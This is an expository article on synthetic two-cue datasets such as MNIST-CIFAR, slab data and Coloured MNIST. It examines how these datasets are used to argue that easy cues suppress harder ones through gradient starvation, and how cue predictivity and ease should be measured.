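# Synthetic two-cue datasets as tests of feature suppression in neural networks

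## What two-cue datasets are and what they are used to argue

A two-cue dataset is a set of examples in which two cues each predict the label, one easy for a neural network to learn and the other harder. Researchers build the dataset, train a network on it, and then check which cue the network uses. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a version that later work has often reused. Each image stacks two smaller pictures, a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection and a small colour photograph from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. In one class, the digit is always a 0 and the photograph always shows a car. In the other, the digit is always a 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle is therefore enough to classify every image correctly.

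The dataset is called MNIST-CIFAR, and stacked images of this general kind are called Dominoes. The dataset is still used as a model system, for instance in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers take such images as evidence for the general claim that learning an easy cue stops a network from learning a harder one, and that a mechanism called gradient starvation is the reason.

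### How a network learns a label

A classifier assigns a label to an input, here an image. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The outputs of the second-to-last layer are the network's representation of the image. The final layer computes a weighted sum of them, called the logit. The network predicts one class if the logit is positive and the other if it is negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit z into a probability. For example, a logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 3 gives about 95%.

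Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a logit z, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yz)). It is large when the logit has the wrong sign, and it approaches zero without reaching it as the logit grows in the right direction. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

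With cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives to the correct label. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) write this out for a small network in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. This slope scales each example's effect on the weights. It is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but 0.01 when p is 0.99, a fiftieth as large. So an example that the network already classifies with confidence has almost no further effect on the weights, whatever else it contains.

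### Why natural data cannot settle the question

Researchers normally test a classifier on new images from the training distribution, meaning the same source as the training images. This measures accuracy but doesn't show which cue the classifier used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which the task is to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons also have fewer white pixels. Any one of three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, would do well on new images from the same distribution.

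Telling the rules apart requires a shifted test distribution, meaning test images in which the old relation between cues and labels no longer holds, such as stars in the corners where the moons used to be. The cue that still predicts the label in the shifted test is the core cue, and the one that no longer does is the spurious cue. The person who designs the test decides which is which, because nothing in the training images marks shape as core and position as spurious. In MNIST-CIFAR, either the digit or the vehicle can be the core cue, depending on which half of the image the tester scrambles.

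Networks trained on natural data can also be tested on shifted data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. This is good evidence that the network used an unintended cue, but much weaker evidence that the token prevented it from learning what a diseased lung looks like, which is the kind of claim at issue here.

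To support the stronger claim, an experimenter would want to know which scans show visible signs of disease and how well those signs alone would predict the diagnosis. She would also want to delete either the token or the lung without altering the other, and to retrain the network after changing how often the token appears with the disease. Natural data rarely allows any of this, because its cues are unlabelled, entangled and fixed in strength. Shah and colleagues use the example of white swans and bears. Colour sorts most of the pictures correctly but fails on polar bears, while shape could sort almost all of them. But repainting a swan also changes its shading and its contrast with the water, which alters the outline.

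Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, point out that a superficial cue can be invisible to the eye and take formal tools to find, such as Fourier analysis, which splits an image into slow and fast variations of brightness. An experimenter who lists two cues for a set of photographs may therefore miss the one that the network uses.

Stacked images avoid these problems because the builder knows which pixels carry which cue, can swap the photograph and keep the digit, and can decide whether the digit matches the label in every image or in nine out of ten. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) goes further, using numerical data to control two properties of each cue independently: its predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract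 it from the input. The drawback is that these datasets are artificial, and whether that is acceptable depends on what one wants to conclude.

### Suppression, starvation and simplicity bias

Feature suppression is an outcome in which a network learns a cue less well, or not at all, because another cue is present in training. Identifying it therefore requires comparing two training runs, one on the stacked images and one on images without informative digits. If a network learns to tell cars from trucks without informative digits but fails to when they are present, the digits suppressed the vehicle cue. If it fails in both runs, the vehicle cue was too hard to learn and was not suppressed. According to *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024), a network may be unable to learn a cue at all if the cue lies in an unfavourable direction in the space of inputs.

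Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for suppression. Suppose the network learns the digits early in training, and the digit alone gives the correct label with a probability of 0.99 on nearly every image. Training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, which is then only 0.01 per image. That error is also the only thing that could push the weights towards recognising vehicles, so the network learns vehicles very slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed this idea into a mathematical theory and called starvation "a leading cause" of lopsided feature learning in networks trained with cross-entropy. The paper illustrates it with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no more errors on the book, so training no longer pushes it to learn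 chess, even though the diagrams still contain everything it would need.

The term "gradient starvation" is slightly older than this theory. Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined it for a case in which a frequent cue holds back a rarer but equally informative one. Frequency differs from simplicity, since a rare cue can be very simple. Pezeshki and colleagues informally describe starvation as a fading gradient, but they formally define one feature as starving another when strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. That is very nearly a definition of suppression, so starvation would accompany suppression by stipulation. The interesting question is whether the fading gradient causes suppression, and we can ask it only if "starvation" means only the fading gradient.

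Simplicity bias is broader than either. Shah and colleagues describe it as the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a model's tendency to adopt the easiest cue when several would each suffice for perfect accuracy. The bias is extreme when the network uses only the simplest cue. These descriptions don't explain why the tendency exists, and there are several candidate explanations.

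Geirhos and colleagues list two separate explanations for the bias towards simple features: cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor, and the usual forms of gradient descent favour simple functions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an argument that training does not cause the bias, because networks with random weights already show it. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers another explanation, that training amplifies the simple features so much that the network in effect forgets the other features it had at random initialisation.

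Pezeshki and colleagues treat simplicity bias as another name for gradient starvation. This seems mistaken, or at least unhelpful, because simplicity bias, suppression and starvation do not always occur together. A network may learn the easy cue first and the hard cue later, which is simplicity bias without lasting suppression. If the forgetting account is right, suppression can also occur without starvation.

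Starvation might even help the harder cue in some cases. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this could happen when a minority of training examples contradict the easy cue. As the network fits the examples that agree with the easy cue, they contribute less to the gradient, and the minority supplies a growing share of it. That share may eventually be enough to push a capable network towards the harder cue. MNIST-CIFAR has no such minority, since every 0 is paired with a car, so results on it are a poor guide to datasets that do have one.

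### The argument in six steps

To get from a stack of digits and vehicles to a conclusion about neural networks in general, one needs roughly the following.

1. The builder of the dataset knows each cue's predictivity, meaning the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only that cue.
2. One cue is easier than the other, by a measure that the builder fixed in advance.
3. The trained network does not rely on the harder cue: its output hardly changes when someone alters that cue and leaves the easy one alone.
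4. The network failed to learn the harder cue, and did not merely leave it unused.
5. Gradient starvation caused the failure.
6. The same happens in natural data and in large pretrained models.

No step follows from the ones before it, so each can fail on its own.

If the photographs predict the label less well than the builder supposes, it is statistically sensible for a network to rely on the digit. Every image in the first class of MNIST-CIFAR contains a car, but a tiny photograph may not always hold enough information to tell a car from a truck, and nobody has the best possible classifier to check this with. Confusing predictivity with ease also causes problems. Hermann and colleagues object that the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues conflates the two in its notion of a feature's "strength".

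The claim that networks use the easier cue is circular unless ease is measured in a way fixed in advance. If "easy" just means "the cue that the network ended up using", no experiment could show a network using the harder one. Shah and colleagues measure ease by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from a cue. This measure suits their numerical data well, but with pictures, the ranking of cues by ease rests on an analogy between the digit and the simpler numerical cue.

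Whether a network appears to rely on a cue depends on what one measures. Suppose the digit contributes +10 or −10 to the logit, and the vehicle contributes +1 or −1. When the digit contributes +10, replacing a car with a truck lowers the logit from 11 to 9. The network responds to the vehicle, but accuracy does not show the effect because changing the vehicle never changes the predicted label.

A network whose logit does not move at all may still have learned about vehicles. Its representation could separate cars from trucks perfectly while the final layer gives that information a weight of zero. Researchers test for this with last-layer retraining, in which they freeze the rest of the network and refit only the final layer. Refitting can recover a cue that the network learned but left unused, but it can do little for a cue that the network never learned. The same distinction matters when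 judging proposed remedies, such as the training penalty that *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. Accuracy on the photographs might improve because the network learned more about vehicles or because it used what it had already learned.

The dataset's design complicates the inference to gradient starvation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor of its training labels. In its account, the network settles on the rule that minimises L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit rule predicts perfectly, so its D is zero.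 The vehicle rule can do no better and takes longer to describe, so the digit rule has the lower total for every value of N.

Gradient starvation predicts that the network will use only the digit, but so does the compression account, which does not involve gradients. Exclusive use of the digit therefore does not favor either account. To test whether starvation is responsible, researchers must either alter the gradient and observe what changes or use a dataset for which the two accounts predict different results.

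Shah and colleagues offered their datasets as a testbed and only conjectured that the problems hold more widely. Şirin and colleagues note that one of those problems, lower accuracy even on test data that resembles the training data, had been shown only on synthetic data. There are reasons to expect different results with natural data and large pretrained models. Natural images contain many cues, most of them imperfect, so there will often be examples that contradict the easy one. A large pretrained model may already represent the harder cue, in which case further training can hardly have prevented the model from learning it.

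One part of the argument can also hold for real data without the others. Geirhos and colleagues mention classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Those classifiers rely on the background. The beach photographs cannot show whether the classifiers also failed to learn what a cow looks like, or whether a fading gradient contributed.

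## How the datasets are built and how predictive each cue is

A network's reliance on an easy cue is surprising only if a more predictive cue was available. The builder of a two-cue dataset controls this by choosing how often each cue agrees with the label. The main designs have different parameters for setting this agreement, and the builder knows the resulting predictivity much more exactly in some designs than in others.

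### Slab data

Slab data is purely numerical, which makes it the easiest design to control. Shah and colleagues build it from three kinds of coordinate, which they call blocks. In a linear block, positive examples take values spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples take values between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero classifies every example correctly.

A noisy linear block has a noise setting, p. A fraction 1 − p of the examples follow the linear pattern, and the rest take values between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class. Even the best rule based on this coordinate gets only half of these noisy examples right, so the block's predictivity is 1 − p/2, or 95% at the default p = 0.1.

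In a k-slab block, the two classes occupy k bands that alternate along the coordinate. With three bands and the default settings, negative examples lie between about −0.27 and 0.27, and positive examples lie beyond 0.47 on either side. The predictivity is again 100%, but the rule now needs k − 1 thresholds. The gap between neighbouring bands is 0.2 wide, as in the linear block, so the slabs are not harder because of a smaller gap between classes. With five or seven bands, the builders sample the outermost bands less often than the inner ones to give the two classes equal variance.

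Shah and colleagues combine these blocks into several datasets.

| Dataset | Easy cue | Its predictivity | Hard cue | Its predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-k | one linear coordinate | 100% | many k-slab coordinates | 100% |
| Noisy LMS-k | one noisy linear coordinate | 95% | many k-slab coordinates | 100% |
| MS-(5,7) | one 5-slab coordinate | 100% | many 7-slab coordinates | 100% |
| LSN | one linear coordinate | 100% | one 3-slab coordinate | 100% |

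LMS-k stands for "linear and multiple k-slabs", and k is 5 or 7 in the experiments. The data has 50 coordinates by default, so an LMS-5 example has one easy cue and 49 separate copies of the hard cue. MS-(5,7) is a useful check because its easy cue is the 5-slab block, which is the hard cue in LMS-5. MS-5 has only 5-slab coordinates, so it can be used to test whether a network can learn slabs when no easier cue is available.

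LSN is a simplified version for mathematical proofs. Its linear coordinate equals the label, −1 or 1. Its slab coordinate is 0 for every negative example and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for every positive example. The remaining coordinates are random noise.

Before training, Shah and colleagues multiply the data by a random rotation matrix. Without this step, one of the network's 50 inputs would be the easy cue, and the network could isolate it by putting weight on that input alone. After the rotation, every input is a mixture of all 50 coordinates. Rotation preserves distances, so the gaps between the bands and the predictivity of each cue stay the same. An experimenter can still alter a single cue by changing its coordinate before rotating.

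### Stacked images

In the MNIST-CIFAR images, the digit takes the role of the linear coordinate and the photograph takes the role of the slabs. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 64 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. Since MNIST digits are smaller than CIFAR-10 photographs and have no colour, Shah and colleagues padded the digits with black pixels and copied them into all three channels. They also built two versions with other classes, one pairing the digits 1 and 4 with cars and trucks, and the other pairing 0 and 1 with aeroplanes and ships.

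The builder of a dataset can only estimate how predictive photographs this small are. Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, an image network, on the car and truck photographs alone, and it reached 95.4% accuracy. This is a lower bound on the photographs' predictivity, since a better classifier might score higher.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) added two settings to the design, one of which is the difficulty of the lower picture. The upper half always shows a 0 or a 1. Depending on the version, the lower half shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), or the usual car or truck. For each version, they also trained a network on images with the upper half blacked out to estimate how well the lower picture alone predicts the label.

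Their other setting is the share of training images in which the digit matches the label: 100%, 99% or 95%. Papers usually call this share the strength of the spurious correlation, though it is an agreement rate, not a correlation coefficient. The lower picture always determines the label, so it is the core cue and the digit is the spurious one. Images in which the two halves disagree form the minority groups. In the validation and test sets, all four combinations of digit and lower picture are equally common.

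### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Coloured MNIST to test a training method meant to discard unreliable cues. They first gave each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped this label at random on 25% of the images to get the final label. Last, they coloured the digit red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, and swapped the colour on a fixed share of the images.

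The colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second and only 10% in the test set. The method under test compares the two training sets to find a cue whose relation to the label is the same in both, which is true of the digit but not of the colour.

Label noise makes a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly and ignores the colour is right only 75% of the time. As Arjovsky and colleagues say, the dataset is designed to make colour the stronger cue.

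Other datasets with nearly the same name lack this property. Kirichenko and colleagues' ColorMNIST has five colours and five classes, each a pair of digits such as 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. Each class has its own colour, which appears on a chosen share of its images, and the rest get one of the other four colours at random. The dataset has no flipped labels, so the digit is fully predictive and the colour can at most be equally predictive.

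*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces another variant, in which colours are assigned at random and images are then selected so that colour correlates with the label. The probability of a label given the whole image is then the same in training and at test, so the best classifier for the training images is also the best one for the test images, which is not true of the original Coloured MNIST. The phrase "relies on colour in Coloured MNIST" can therefore describe sensible behaviour or a mistake, depending on which dataset the writer means.

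In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a version with no noise in either cue. They put a 2×2-pixel patch in the corner of each image, red for the digit 0 and green for the digits 1 and 2. At test, they swap the patch colours.

### Designs with a dial for predictivity

The datasets above mostly fix predictivity at one or a few values. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built two datasets that vary it over a range. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The shape has a random position and a tilt of up to 45 degrees, and its texture is fine enough to recognise from a ten-by-ten-pixel square. The dataset has 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

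Each training set is a sample from this pool in which two of the attributes are correlated. Each value of one attribute is paired with a value of the other, and the probability that an item has the paired value ranges from 0.1 to 1. At 0.5, for example, half of the triangles are red and the rest have other colours at random, while half of the trapezoids are orange. At 0.1, the attributes are unrelated because there are ten colours.

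The label in Trifeature is always one of the three attributes, so that attribute is fully predictive and the correlated one is at most as predictive. The choice of label determines whether the easier cue is also the more predictive one. If colour is easier than shape, it is the weaker cue when the network is trained on shape labels and the stronger cue when the same images are labelled by colour. Hermann and Lampinen also keep some attribute values out of the training set, so a network trained to classify texture, for instance, is validated on shapes or colours that were not in its training data.

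Their other dataset consists of strings of 32 zeros and ones. A single layer of weights can extract the easy cue from the first 16 numbers. The hard cue lies in the last 16 and requires an exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true and that no single layer can compute. The hard cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. They vary the easy cue's agreement from 50%, which is chance, to 100%, so it is less predictive than the hard cue at some settings and more predictive at others.

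### When both cues are fully predictive

In LMS-k, MS-(5,7), LSN and the original MNIST-CIFAR, either cue alone is enough to classify every training example, with the reservation about photographs given above, so there is no single best classifier. In MNIST-CIFAR, for example, a rule that uses only the digit, an ideal rule that uses only the vehicle, and any sensible combination of the two all have perfect accuracy.

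The training data also does not determine which label is correct when the cues conflict, since no training image shows, for example, a 0 stacked on a truck. Testing a network on such an image shows which rule it learned, but the answer "car" is not a statistical error.

This makes the design good for detecting a preference between cues, because the network can't improve its accuracy by preferring either one. It also means that any objection to the preference must be based on something other than accuracy on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues base theirs on robustness. They consider a classifier for LMS-5 that averages one rule for each coordinate. Its margin, the smallest distance from any example to the decision boundary, grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so an adversary has to disturb many coordinates at once to change its answer. A classifier that uses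 only the linear coordinate fails after a small change to that coordinate.

### When the easy cue is weaker

In noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate predicts the label 95% of the time, and any one of the 7-slab coordinates predicts it perfectly. A network that uses only the linear coordinate, as Shah and colleagues report theirs does, therefore loses five percentage points of accuracy. This is a failure on ordinary test data, so no unusual test set is needed to show it.

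The best classifier can still use the easy cue, the linear coordinate, when its value lies outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and use a slab coordinate inside that range. It can identify the examples where the linear coordinate is uninformative because their values on that coordinate are close to zero.

The easy cue in the 95% version of Dominoes is as predictive as the one in noisy LMS-7, but the remaining 5% of images, the minority images, contain a clear digit that indicates the wrong class. A network that has learned only the easy cue will be unsure about the ambiguous examples in noisy LMS-7 but confidently wrong about the minority images in Dominoes. The slope of the loss, which is one minus the probability of the correct label, is therefore about 0.5 on the ambiguous examples and close to 1 on the minority images. As a result, two datasets with a 95% predictive easy cue can differ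 considerably in how strongly they push a network to learn the hard cue.

Predictivity describes the best possible classifier given the whole distribution, but a network has only its training examples. Hermann and Lampinen train on 256 of their binary strings. Suppose the easy cue is right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%. On the compression account of Marty and colleagues, correcting the easy rule's predictions takes about 0.72 bits per label and correcting the hard rule's takes about 0.47, so the hard rule saves about 65 bits over 256 examples. If the hard rule takes over 65 bits more to describe than the easy rule, the easy rule still gives the shorter total description. With a small training set, preferring a less predictive but simpler cue may therefore be reasonable.

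### When the easy cue is stronger

In the Coloured MNIST training data, colour is both the easier cue and the more predictive one. The two training sets contain 30,000 images each, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same data. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one set and 90% in the other, so it agrees in 85% of the combined data. The digit agrees with the label in 75%.

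The colour depends on the final label and on nothing else about the image, so the colour and the digit are independent given the label. Their probabilities given the label can therefore be multiplied.

| Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
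| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

The cues conflict in 32.5% of the training images, and the colour is right in about 65% of those conflicts (21.25% of all training images). The best classifier therefore always predicts the class that the colour indicates, since the choice of cue makes no difference when the two agree. It is right on 85% of the training distribution. At test, the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 10%.

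Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same result by reducing the dataset to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour. They calculate the best prediction for each of the four combinations, and its sign always follows the colour. When the colour is reversed at test, these predictions are wrong 90% of the time.

Networks with ordinary training score far below chance on the Coloured MNIST test set, and therefore behave much as the best classifier for the training data would. Their reliance on colour is not by itself evidence of suppression, because a network that had learned the digits perfectly and weighed them correctly against colour would rely on colour too.

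The best classifier does use the digit to some extent. A cue with predictivity q adds plus or minus log(q/(1 − q)) to the logit, which is 1.73 for the colour and 1.10 for the digit. When the cues agree, the contributions add up to 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. When they conflict, the difference of 0.64 in the colour's favour gives the 65% found above. Replacing a low digit with a high one should therefore move the logit by 2.2, even though it never changes the predicted class.

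A network underuses the digit if the digit moves its logit by much less than 2.2. Test accuracy alone cannot show this, because a classifier that weighs the digit perfectly and one that ignores it both score 10%.

The same reasoning applies to any two such cues, provided the classes are equally common and the cues are independent given the label. The stronger cue decides every case and the weaker one only adjusts the confidence. A small change to how the dataset is built can reverse which cue is stronger. Kamath and colleagues also consider a version in which the digit disagrees with the label in only 10% of the images, and the colour in 20% of one training set and 25% of the other. This gives the digit a predictivity of 90% and the pooled colour 77.5%. The best classifier follows the digit whenever the two cues conflict, so it still scores 90% when the colours are reversed. If a network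 followed the colour on this version, that would be evidence of a bias towards the easy cue.

In data that resembles the slabs, the easy cue can also be the more predictive one. Vasudeva and colleagues replace the bands of LSN with overlapping bell-shaped clusters, which they consider more realistic. The first coordinate is centred on a positive value for one class and a negative value for the other. The second is centred on zero for the negative class and on plus or minus 0.3 for the positive class. The best classifier has a bent boundary that uses both coordinates.

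In the main finite-sample experiment of that paper, the clusters are centred at about 0.46 and −0.61 on the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the best threshold on this coordinate is right about 99.6% of the time. On the second coordinate, where the standard deviation is 0.15, the best rule is right only about 78% of the time. A network that learns a straight boundary ignoring the second coordinate does show a preference for simple rules, but using this harder cue as well would improve its accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. In noisy LMS-7, by contrast, ignoring the slabs lowers accuracy by five percentage points, and the slabs alone would be enough to classify the data.

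### How Dominoes changed

Several datasets share the name Dominoes but differ in how often the digit matches the label. In the 2020 version by Shah and colleagues, the digit matched the label in every image. Kirichenko and colleagues kept that version in 2022 and added versions in which the digit matched in 99% and 95% of images. Vasudeva and colleagues used 95% in 2025. In *HSFM* (2026), Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues put the digit below the photograph and use a training set that pairs 3,592 cars with a 0 and 398 cars with a 1. The numbers are reversed for trucks. The digit therefore matches the label in 90% of the 7,980 training images and contradicts it in the other 796.

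When the digit is 100% predictive, a rule that uses only the digit makes no training errors, so the experiment tests which of two perfect rules the network adopts. When the digit is 90% predictive, the digit-only rule misclassifies 796 training images, which the network could classify correctly by using the photograph. The experiment then tests whether the network learns the harder cue when doing so would reduce its training errors.

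The difference affects the gradient. With a 90% match, the digit-only rule with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives a probability of 0.9 to the class that the digit indicates. For a network that has learned this rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit has size 0.1 on each majority image and 0.9 on each minority image. There are nine times as many majority images, so the two kinds contribute equally to the average size over the training set, 0.09 each.

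The two contributions have opposite signs for the weights that respond to the digit, so they cancel and the digit rule has stopped changing. They add up for any weights that respond to the vehicle, because the photograph indicates the correct label in both kinds of image. The total pressure to learn vehicles is 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, when the network gives both classes equal probability. Half of the 0.18 comes from the minority, which is a tenth of the images.

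If the digit matches the label in a share c of the images, the remaining pressure to learn anything else is 2c(1 − c), which is 0.095 at 95% and about 0.02 at 99%. At 100% there is no such floor, so the pressure keeps shrinking towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the digit. Gradient starvation requires a fading gradient, and therefore only in the 2020 version can the gradient fade without limit.

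The calculation assumes that some weights already respond to vehicles, which may not be true early in training. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn what a truck looks like. The network could instead memorise each minority image, which would remove the training errors without helping the network classify new images.

Results from these versions therefore need to be compared with care. A network that learns the photograph when the other cue is 95% predictive does not refute the finding that networks ignore the photograph when the other cue is 100% predictive, and Kirichenko and colleagues state that their results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues. A network that ignores the photograph when the other cue is 90% predictive is less accurate than it could be, whereas ignoring the photograph in the 2020 version does not reduce accuracy.

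The actual gain from using the photograph instead of the digit depends on how accurately the network can classify the photographs. If its accuracy could not exceed the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached, the photograph would be clearly more predictive than the digit in the 90% version, about equally predictive in the 95% version, and less predictive in the 99% version. In the 99% version, such a network would be more accurate if it followed the digit in most conflicts, except where the photograph was unusually clear. The versions with 7s and 9s or with clothing can therefore be easier to interpret, if a network trained on the lower picture alone is almost perfectly accurate.

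Recent papers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious cue the network classifies worst. The meaning of this score also depends on the version of the dataset. A digit-only rule gets every minority image wrong, so in all versions its worst-group accuracy is 0% and its average accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. On the training distribution, however, that rule is as accurate as any other in the 2020 version, while in the 2026 version it is ten percentage points less accurate than a rule that classifies the photograph perfectly.

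Yazdan Parast and colleagues also start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may be able to tell cars from trucks before it is trained on any domino images.

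## What it means for one cue to be easier

Agreement rates determine how predictive each cue is, but a two-cue dataset also needs a ranking of its cues by ease, and that ranking can't come from the experiment's result. Suppose a researcher trains a network on stacked images, finds that it uses the digit, and concludes that networks prefer easy cues. If her only reason for calling the digit easy is that networks use it, she would have called the vehicle easy had the network used that instead, so she has learned only that this network used the digit.

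Hermann and colleagues define a cue's availability as whatever makes a model likelier to use the cue than "a purely statistical account would predict". Taken alone, that definition is circular. Their synthetic experiments avoid the problem by setting specific properties of each cue before training and then checking whether those properties affect what the network uses, so the experiments could have found no effect.

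A measure of ease should therefore be available before anyone trains a network on both cues together, and it should be possible for the network to rely on the cue that the measure rates as harder. The three main candidates are the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, how a network learns each cue when trained on it alone, and the properties that Hermann and colleagues manipulate.

### Counting linear pieces

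In slab data, the number of linear pieces is 1 for a linear coordinate and k − 1 for a k-slab coordinate, regardless of which network is trained on the data. By this measure, a network should rely on a linear coordinate over a 5-slab one, and on a 5-slab coordinate over a 7-slab one. Shah and colleagues report both results.

Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer trained on LSN relies on the linear coordinate even if the gap between the classes is much narrower there than on the slab coordinate. Networks therefore don't always prefer the cue with the wider gap.

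But the count describes only the shape of the boundary, so multiplying a coordinate by 100 leaves the count unchanged, even though it can greatly affect how a network learns. Structural counts can also rank cues wrongly. *Complexity Matters* (2024) builds its cues from functions of several bits. A parity function depends on whether the number of ones is odd. A staircase function adds up products of one bit, two bits and so on, so a network can learn it in steps. The two functions can both have the same degree d, the length of the longest product, but the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with d for parity and only polynomially for the staircase.

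This problem probably doesn't affect slab data at the sizes used. Shah and colleagues note that gradient methods are known to fail on such periodic functions when there are many bands, but that networks quickly learn slab data with five or seven bands.

### Training on each cue alone

A more direct method is to train a network on one cue at a time and measure its performance. Final accuracy is a poor measure of ease because it mixes ease with predictivity. Networks can reach 100% accuracy on either the linear coordinate or the slabs of LMS-7, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. In noisy LMS-7, the slabs allow higher accuracy and so should be easier, yet the networks use the linear coordinate. The same problem affects another convention that *Complexity Matters* finds in earlier work, which represents each cue as a single bit and measures its simplicity by the noise added to it.

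Learning speed is a better measure of how easy a cue is. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) compares the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, that a network needs to learn each cue. Symbols took by far the most, while all the other cues took fewer than 100. When a low-level pattern and a symbol were equally present, the network relied more on the pattern.

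Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use a measure called prediction depth. At each layer, they classify an image by a vote among the reference images whose outputs at that layer are most similar to its own. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the vote no longer changes, so an image with a low depth needs only a few layers.

Researchers measured the mean depth for each of several image collections, including KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. They then stacked images from pairs of collections to make Dominoes. In training, the upper image always matched the label. At test, they blanked it out to see whether a ResNet18, a common image network, could classify the lower one.

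| Upper half (mean depth) | Lower half (mean depth) | Accuracy with upper half blanked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

In the first five rows, the network uses the half with the lower depth and, where that is the upper half, its accuracy falls to chance without it. This is good evidence for the measure, because the ranking came from separate training runs. In the last row, the networks should have relied entirely on the patch, a white square in the corner of one class's images, but they kept some ability to recognize the digits. Results varied widely across the four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This row also has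 the smallest difference in depth, which suggests that the ranking is reliable only when the cues differ substantially in depth.

Murali and colleagues also give a formal definition that is closer to circular. They call a spurious cue harmful if the labels become harder to predict once its link to them is broken. On KMNIST, the mean depth was 1.06 with a patch and 5.25 without one. But the depth is low because the trained network uses the patch, so this comparison detects reliance that already exists. It is useful for finding shortcuts but can't explain why the network came to rely on them.

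### Whether ease belongs to the cue or to the network

Training a network on one cue at a time measures how easy each cue is for that network, and the ranking may differ for another network. Murali and colleagues put a white patch in the bottom left corner of images of even digits and in the bottom right corner of images of odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network learned to use the patch. A Deep Sets network processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position, so it could not tell the two corners apart or use the patch.

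Changing a single constant in a network can also change which cue it relies on. *Neural Redshift* (2024) tests this on a task similar to Coloured MNIST by multiplying the input to every activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, by a constant. With a small constant, the untrained network computes simple functions, and after training it relies on colour. Accuracy on the digit is highest at an intermediate constant, where the untrained network computes more complex functions.

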